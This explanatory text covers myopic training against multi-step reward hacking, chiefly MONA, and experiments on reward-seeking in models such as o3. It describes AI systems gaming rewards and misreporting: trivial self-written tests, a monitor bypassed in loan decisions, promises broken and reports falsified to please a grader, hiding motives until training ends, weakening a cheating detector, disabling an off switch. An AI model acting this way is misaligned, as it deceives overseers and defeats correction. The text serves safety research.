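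Under *causal indifference*, a method proposed in 2016, an agent plans for a world where people tell it to shut down and a world where they don't, and gives each a fixed weight that its actions can't change. *Human Control* (2023) describes this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the agent's action to the shutdown instruction.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, an early shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of shutdown is 50%. Disabling the off switch subtracts 1 from the total. Saving progress subtracts 0.5 and makes an early shutdown worth 2.

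| Action | Ordinary agent | Agent with fixed 50-50 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 4 |
| Save progress | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The ordinary agent disables the switch, while the indifferent agent saves its progress and leaves the switch alone. But if the switch breaks by itself, the indifferent agent has no reason to repair it, because the repair would take effort and wouldn't change the weights.

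## Using short windows with an overseer's judgement of the future

A stop-gradient or a removed path helps only if the designer knows which effect to exclude. MONA, a Google DeepMind method, is for cases where nobody can list the unwanted effects in advance. It credits each step only with its own reward and an overseer's approval.

The method targets *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack *multi-step* if at least two of its steps were needed together and neither would have earned the reward alone. Such plans can be hard to recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, top players first took it for a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. In a task with a flawed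 reward, a strange plan that scores well might be brilliant or exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

### The two objectives

Let aᵢ be the action at step i, rᵢ its reward and T the last step.

| Training | What it maximises, on average, when choosing aᵢ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the reward at step T |
| MONA | rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ |

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's approval. In practice, a single score can serve as both.

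In the earlier "a report on sales" example, suppose the assistant has a third option besides guessing the year or asking which year the user means. It can persuade the user that a rough report is the best anyone could expect, which makes the user rate the next reply highly.

| First reply | Score now | Next score | Overseer's approval | Two-turn return | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the year | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
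| Ask which year | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Lower the user's expectations | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A one-turn window without approval favours guessing, the two-turn return favours lowering the user's expectations, and MONA favours asking. The overseer gives the reply that lowers expectations a low score because it doesn't seem useful, and doesn't need to know that lower expectations lead to higher ratings.

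The change to the training code is small. After the model makes its attempts, the software splits each one into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already there, and runs the usual policy-gradient update. The approval can come from human ratings, a reward model, or another language model that judges by written principles. The approval resembles the learned value functions described earlier, except that those learn from what happened after each step, while the overseer isn't supposed to use the observed consequences of the agent's actions.

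### Easy tests in a coding task

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment has two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash first reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests for it, then writes a program that should pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

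Both training methods use the same scores, but only ordinary training adds the program's score to the return for writing the tests. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, which is worth 0.09 after weighting, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training gives a return of 0.69 for writing thorough tests and 1.09 for writing trivial ones, while MONA gives 0.09 for either.

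In runs with ten random seeds, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The ordinarily trained models scored higher than the MONA models on the training reward but lower on a held-out set of high-quality tests. The MONA models also tried easy tests during training, but the updates didn't reinforce them.

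MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, because the test score ignored coverage. The MONA models' more varied tests therefore probably reflect habits that Gemini already had. The experiment was also somewhat artificial. Gemini had little left to learn because Google had trained it so heavily on similar problems, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues believe this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

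In a loan-review task run with five seeds, ordinary training led the same model to base its decisions on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training didn't produce the unwanted behaviour, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

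### Longer horizons in the camera gridworld

The remaining experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points at every step. The designers want it to push in one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push in both.

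Suppose the intended route takes 4 steps and the hack takes 12. Their total rewards are 0.96 and 1.88, so an agent trained on the rewards of the next 12 steps prefers the hack. If only the next 4 steps count, the reward for the second box comes too late to be included.

Farquhar and colleagues varied this horizon from 1 step, which is MONA, to the full 50, which is ordinary training. They set the approval to the value of each position for an agent that does the task as intended, and in some runs they added random noise. With accurate approval and a horizon of 1 step, the agent learned to push in a single box. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

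Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, although it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval. In a version of the game where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, harder hacks appeared only at longer horizons. A developer who knew how many steps a hack required could set the horizon just below that number. In practice nobody knows the number, so the developer has to guess cautiously.

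Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because the agent never discovered the hack, by starting from an agent that already hacked every time. Training with MONA removed the hack in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. The approval in this test came from an agent that already did the task correctly, and a human overseer's approval would be less exact.

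### How real consequences get back into the score

Multi-step hacking can return if developers replace forecasts with measurements, which they may be tempted to do because forecasts take effort and can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tested this replacement in the loan task. After the trained model's first step, a frozen model made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the first step. The frozen model doesn't learn, so the trained model couldn't coordinate with its own future self. Multi-step hacking still returned, and nationality again affected the decisions.

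The window in the code was still one step long, but the approval now depended on what the frozen model did next. Training therefore rewarded anything in the first step that led the frozen model to a higher-scoring decision, whether or not a person understood why it worked. The first step could affect its own reward through a later state, which the earlier diagram of MONA excludes. CollabLLM also creates such a path by scoring on simulated later turns.

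Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone after this step | Steps that would help the overseer |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose purpose the overseer can see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Hacks that the forecaster expects to score well |
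| The overseer finishes the task and gets a score | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Any hack that works, as in ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it for the main language-model experiments. A prediction market can go wrong because traders who spot a hack may correctly forecast a high score without mentioning that the designers wouldn't want the hack.

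*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval learned from data in the camera gridworld. The approval for a step was the predicted chance that it belonged to the intended behaviour minus the predicted chance that it belonged to the hack, with a simple classifier making each prediction. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval in DeepMind's released data. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time.

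The result provides little evidence about safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to hack it. The best version had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The classifiers also needed examples of hacks to learn from, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise. Heath took the comparison figures from the released data instead of repeating the full training, so they aren't an independent replication. The language-model experiments don't seem to have an independent replication either.

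### What a short window gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, the model can still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, and that developers should combine MONA with other methods of oversight. Their argument depends on keeping the steps small, because a hack within one large step can be as hard to detect as one spread over many steps.

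MONA also tends to earn less reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. When the reward is accurate, earning less means worse performance. For example, an overseer would have had to understand Move 37 in advance to approve it, and the experts didn't. When the reward is flawed, a model can earn less and do better work, as happened in the coding task.

The agent can exceed the overseer's skill. Suppose the approval equals the reward that a human expert would earn after taking over from the agent. At each step, the agent then learns to choose the action that would work best if the expert finished the task. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises this objective perfectly does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

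However, forecasting is harder than waiting for results. If an agent emails a supplier, a longer window can include the supplier's answer, while MONA's overseer has to judge the email before seeing any answer. The overseer also has to judge every turn. The coding agents mentioned earlier averaged 64 turns per attempt, so they would need an average of 64 judgements per attempt instead of one run of the test suite.

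Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that short-sighted training lowers performance, but says it significantly reduces the scope for gaming a reward. The paper also warns that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. They recommended better monitoring first, because developers could probably still find hacks and correct the reward before a catastrophe. They expected this approach to fail once models learn plans that people can't follow. They made an exception to their advice against MONA for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach a model to get past it.

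### Whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted models

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether short-sighted training makes models safer at all. A far-sighted overseer approves of steps that will be useful later, so a model can earn more approval by planning far ahead. Using a short window for each update doesn't stop the model from thinking about what happens after that window.

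Ngo supports this with a short calculation. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action *a* in situation *s*, and define a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in the next situation)

An agent trained on the full return from R learns to prefer the same actions as an agent trained on M alone. For example, if the approval for an action is 8, the best approval available next is 10 and γ is 0.9, then R is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, its return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, the same as the approval. Every one-step training setup therefore has a long-window equivalent that favours the same behaviour, and planning ahead is equally useful in both.

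The equivalence no longer holds if the agent can interfere with the scoring. If an agent tampered with the software so that every later step got full marks, training on the full return would credit the tampering, and every step that led up to it, with all those later scores. One-step training would credit the tampering only with its immediate score. A mistake in the reward may also be more dangerous than a mistake in approval. If the reward is based on a company's reported profits, undetected fraud earns a high reward, whereas under MONA the overseer would have to approve of each step in the fraud.

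But a far-sighted overseer may be manipulated in another way. Ngo imagines a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the rest would contain effective propaganda, an overseer who predicts it in enough detail might be persuaded by it and reward the first paragraph. An overseer who can't predict that much detail is harder to manipulate, but may be unable to judge good plans that depend on details.

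Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. If other training has given a model goals or a character of its own, the model might still carry out a multi-step hack even though no update rewards it.

### Choosing a step size and a horizon

The *step size* is how much an agent does before it receives a reward or a response from its environment. In the coding task, MONA worked because the tests and the program were separate steps. If the model had written both in one response and received one score for them, writing trivial tests and a program that passed them would have been a single-step hack, which MONA would have rewarded just as ordinary training did.

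Most tasks have a natural step, such as one chat reply or one web request. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as it is well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. A more capable model can do more harm in a step of the same length, so the safe size shrinks as models improve.

The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count. A five-step horizon gives no weight to a reward 20 steps away, while a discount factor of 0.9 still gives it 12% of its full weight. Developers can use a short horizon by counting the rewards of the next few steps in full and then adding the overseer's approval of what follows.

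Rewards beyond the horizon can still influence an action indirectly. With a horizon of two steps, the action at step 1 gets credit for the reward at step 2, and the action at step 2 gets credit for the reward at step 3. The reward at step 3 therefore changes what the model does at step 2, which affects which action at step 1 gets credit for the most reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably less dangerous than ordinary training, but hard to predict.

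A longer horizon doesn't always increase total reward either. In one of their examples, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 in total and an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. The two-step agent would choose the second path because its first two rewards add up to 9, compared with −9 on the first.

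A developer could choose both settings as follows:

1. End a step whenever the agent produces something that later scores will depend on, such as tests, a summary for a reviewer or a choice of metric.
2. Shorten the steps until the overseer can reliably tell good ones from bad ones and no single step could do serious harm.
3. Start with a horizon of one step and base the approval on forecasts.
4. If the agent can't learn the task, improve the forecasts first, and then lengthen the horizon a little at a time.
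5. At each horizon, compare the training reward with a measure that training never uses. If the reward rises while the other measure falls, shorten the horizon.

The final check requires a trustworthy measure, like the held-out tests in the coding experiment. Developers may not have one for the tasks where they need MONA most. In that case, they should choose a shorter horizon than they would based on the training results alone.

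### Short episodes for long-term results

Developers can also use forecasts to train a model for results that would take too long to observe. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximise its profits over the next year. The company could make very few attempts if each took a year to score, so it can instead use short episodes and reward decisions that seem likely to raise profits. The supervisor may check any early results that are practical to collect, and forecasts the rest.

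One risk is that the model learns to please the supervisor instead of raising profits. A model that aims for long-term profit wastes no effort thinking about the supervisor, but Carlsmith thinks it might still scheme.

Long episodes carry some of this risk too. Training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the distant future, and penalises it for giving up reward within the month to gain something later. But it gives the model practice in reasoning about long-term consequences, which may make longer-term goals more likely to form. Short episodes combined with far-sighted forecasts give the same kind of practice, and the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the model learns to look. Carlsmith concludes that both approaches make goals beyond the episode more likely. The same concern applies to MONA, because its approval rewards steps for being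 useful long after the window has closed.

Forecasts are also less precise than results. A supervisor might correctly expect a plan to make the company successful in three years without foreseeing that it would also harm other people. A reward given after three years could account for that harm, but a reward based on the forecast can't distinguish a model that avoids such harm from one that is indifferent to it.

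## Checking whether a trained model pursues effects outside the window

Tracing the scored window shows which consequences training could have reinforced, but not how the finished model will act on consequences outside the window, because models that treat those consequences very differently can earn the same reward. Carlsmith expects a close look at a training process to reveal many, perhaps all, of its incentives, but thinks experiments are important too.

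### What the window leaves undetermined

Suppose tidying its files would help a coding agent in a later episode but doesn't affect its reward in the current one. On average, the updates then neither reinforce nor discourage tidying, so whether the trained model tidies depends on its earlier training, chance and whatever else the updates changed.

Goals can be undetermined in the same way. Carlsmith gives two reasons why the earlier model, trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes, might instead develop a goal of collecting them for all time. The longer goal might be simpler, and gradient descent may favour simple solutions. It might also persist despite earning slightly less reward, because training allows some imperfection. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which can't have selected for effects a trillion years ahead because it has run for only a few billion years, yet some people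 care about those effects.

Updates can also change a behaviour through its correlation with something the reward favours, as when server crashes became more common along with the quick patch that caused them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for this. Let s be 1 if an attempt shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability. The average of ω is 1, so

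change in the trait's frequency = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Suppose an agent leaves a note for later sessions in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed slightly more often, perhaps because writing a note makes the agent check its work. If an update makes each attempt with a note 1.1 times as likely and each of the others 0.975 times as likely, notes will appear in 22% of attempts, even though the update gave no credit for anything in later sessions.

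Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured change. The model had often been rewarded for following suggestions during training because many of them were right, though it was never rewarded for following a wrong one.

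A behaviour can spread to situations where the model never tried it in training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the rewarded attempts would have had no warning. How often the model had tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. Whether the whole run had started to succeed predicted this better, which suggests that learning carried over from the other rules.

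### Reward on this episode or on every episode

A model might learn to aim at reward itself. It could aim only for *on-episode reward*, which reinforces its present actions, or also for *beyond-episode reward*, which goes to other episodes or other copies of the model.

A model that pursues only on-episode reward loses nothing if its developers withdraw it afterwards, so it has little reason to hide its cheating to stay in use. A model that pursues beyond-episode reward has that reason, and may also cooperate with its other copies.

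Training penalises the broader motive when episodes affect one another. For example, developers can train a model to confess by following each task with a separate episode that rewards an honest account of how the model did the task. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 and a false one earns 0, but a false one keeps developers from fixing a loophole worth 0.5 in each of the next ten episodes. Lying gains 5 in later episodes but loses 1 in this one, and the update for the confession includes only the loss. Copies that share a codebase but receive separate scores face a similar penalty for helping one another. A model also faces this penalty if it spends steps altering its test environment to benefit later episodes, especially if a monitor catches it.

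If episodes are isolated, the model never faces this choice. A model that wants reward for every copy then acts the same way as one that wants reward only for the present episode, so training has little to penalise.

A model may also be predisposed to the broader motive. Text on the internet often refers to an AI system by its model name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers then train the system to have a stable character across conversations. A model that starts to pursue "its" reward might therefore include every copy's reward. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to cheat and then asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though the detector would not have applied to its own episode. This is weak evidence because the researchers had trained the model to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 also occasionally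 expressed concern about a conversation ending, which is some evidence for a narrower self-image.

The penalties could have two effects on a model with the broader motive. The model could lose the motive, which may take only a small change to the weights, since the two motives differ mainly in whose reward counts. Or it could protect the motive by acting as if it wanted only on-episode reward until training ended. This requires the model to understand its training and plan around it, but a model that seeks reward already has to understand how its overseers score it. A model that protects its motive may also be more likely to pass developers' tests, which could lead an outer loop to select that model.

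A model that seeks reward from beyond the episode can easily gain some during training by covering for another copy, so it may often do this and be penalised. A model with the goal of filling the world with paperclips would have less incentive to act on its goal during training, because it would predict that it couldn't succeed then.

In 2026, the researchers who set out this debate tentatively estimated how likely each motive is among reward-seeking models in the near future:

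| What the model wants | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode reward | 55% |
| Beyond-episode reward, and it protects that motive | 25% |
| Beyond-episode reward, without protecting that motive | 20% |

These figures are judgements, and no experiment has measured them. They rest on the expectation that near-future models will be poor at protecting their motives, that a model's idea of itself is easy to change, and that some training episodes will interact. Developers can check their own training runs for such interaction by looking for files, caches and users that episodes share.

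### What o3 did when its beliefs about the grader changed

Testing whether a model seeks reward at all is easier. A model that seeks a high score and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

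The study fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users who prefer loops. For the other, they described the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

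A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents, which described what people and graders prefer but did not show any AI system acting on those preferences. Højmark and colleagues did not put the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might recognise that it was being tested.

The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using comprehensions after reading that EU law favoured them, because it inferred that the leadership must agree. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the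 method always identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets.

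A further test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
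| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Before fine-tuning on the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Documents describing a grader who rewarded honesty therefore made the model more honest, but its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

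These results are good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to what its grader would reward. They don't show which episodes' reward it was pursuing, because breaking the promise raises the expected score on the present episode, and both kinds of reward-seeker would do that. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that please the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that fit training equally well.

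The result may also be specific to certain models or training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

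A small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a model can solve each type of task with a habit specific to that type or by working out what the grader wants. Both approaches earn full reward, but the habit is initially 1,000 times as likely. Each round of training covers one type of task and multiplies the weight of every approach that earned reward by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds:

| Types of task | Rounds on other types of task | Odds of reward-seeking against a given habit |
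|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 to 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 to 1 |
| 10 | 900 | 7.7 to 1 |

Reward-seeking gains weight in every round, while each habit gains weight only in the rounds that use it. The calculation assumes that what the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over fully to the others. If it carries over only partly, reward-seeking's advantage shrinks.

Training in varied environments doesn't by itself favour the pursuit of reward within the episode over the pursuit of reward beyond it, because both motives work in every environment where episodes are isolated. To separate them, training would have to include episodes that affect one another.

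### A test for effects outside the window

A direct test would offer a language model the trade that Krueger and colleagues offered to much simpler learners, a small loss now for a larger gain in a later episode. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in session 1 and can spend a few extra steps on a note about the project. The steps cost 0.05 in session 1, and the note raises another copy's reward in session 2 by 0.3. A developer could run the test as follows:

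1. Before reinforcement learning, measure how often the model writes the note. Check that it understands who will benefit.
2. Train two copies from this starting point on the same tasks and rewards. For one, credit session 1's outputs only with session 1's reward. For the other, credit them with the rewards from both sessions. Stop both after the same number of updates, so that choosing among checkpoints doesn't add an outer loop.
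3. Freeze the weights and offer all three models the trade with later gains of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.
4. In some attempts, let the model know that software will delete the note before session 2.
5. Move the gain to session 3, which is outside both windows.

Writing the note changes the return by −0.05 with the one-session window and by +0.25 with the two-session window. For the one-weight model at even odds, the gradients are −0.0125 and +0.0625, respectively. If the trained copies don't differ in session 2, the developer should first check whether training ran long enough and whether the models wrote any notes during training.

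In step 4, the model must know about the deletion before it chooses whether to write the note. Its weights are frozen, so a deletion it doesn't expect can't affect that choice. During training, even a secret deletion can affect what the model learns, because it removes the note's gain from session 2's reward. A developer could therefore train another copy with the two-session window and delete every note. If that copy doesn't learn to write notes, the benefit probably came from the note's contents.

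Step 5 tests whether a longer window makes a model more likely to pursue effects beyond it. Carlsmith expects that it does, partly because of an intuition he finds hard to justify, since five minutes doesn't seem to be a meaningfully simpler limit than a month. MONA's camera experiment also compared horizons, but it measured cheating within the episode.

| Result | Likely explanation | What the result leaves open |
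|---|---|---|
| The model writes more notes when the later gain is larger | It responds to the later gain | It may expect a present grader to reward helpfulness |
| It writes equally many notes at every gain, including 0 | Habit | It may not have believed the offer |
| It writes no notes | It doesn't pursue gains of this kind and size | It may have recognised the test and hidden its motive |
| The one-session copy writes more notes than the starting model | Training increased a behaviour that its window penalised | The cause could be a correlated trait, a leak between episodes or a broader motive |
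| Only the two-session copy writes notes for session 2 | The longer window taught it to | It may not care about later sessions |
| The two-session copy also writes notes for session 3, but stops if it expects their deletion | It pursues gains past its window | It may want reward, or it may want the project to succeed |
| The starting model writes as many notes as the trained copies | The behaviour came from earlier training | Reinforcement learning may have changed the reason for it |

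Suppose the two-session copy writes the note for session 3 in 85% of attempts when it expects the note to survive and 15% when it expects the note to be deleted, while the starting model's rates are 30% and 28%. The copy's 70-point gap is strong evidence that it responds to the later gain. The starting model's 2-point gap means little, because with 300 attempts per condition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 7 points. The test also needs several training runs, because some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents learned to cooperate and others to defect under identical settings.

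The hardest problem to rule out is that the model recognises the test. In Højmark and colleagues' examples, one model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward this, and another treated a stated grader preference as a trap. Fine-tuning the model on documents about what happens to the notes may arouse less suspicion than explaining this in the prompt. The developer can also deliberately train a model to value later sessions and confirm that the test detects it, much as Højmark and colleagues did with their three planted preferences. This shows that the test can detect the motive in a model that acts on it openly, but a model that protects the motive could still decline to write the note.
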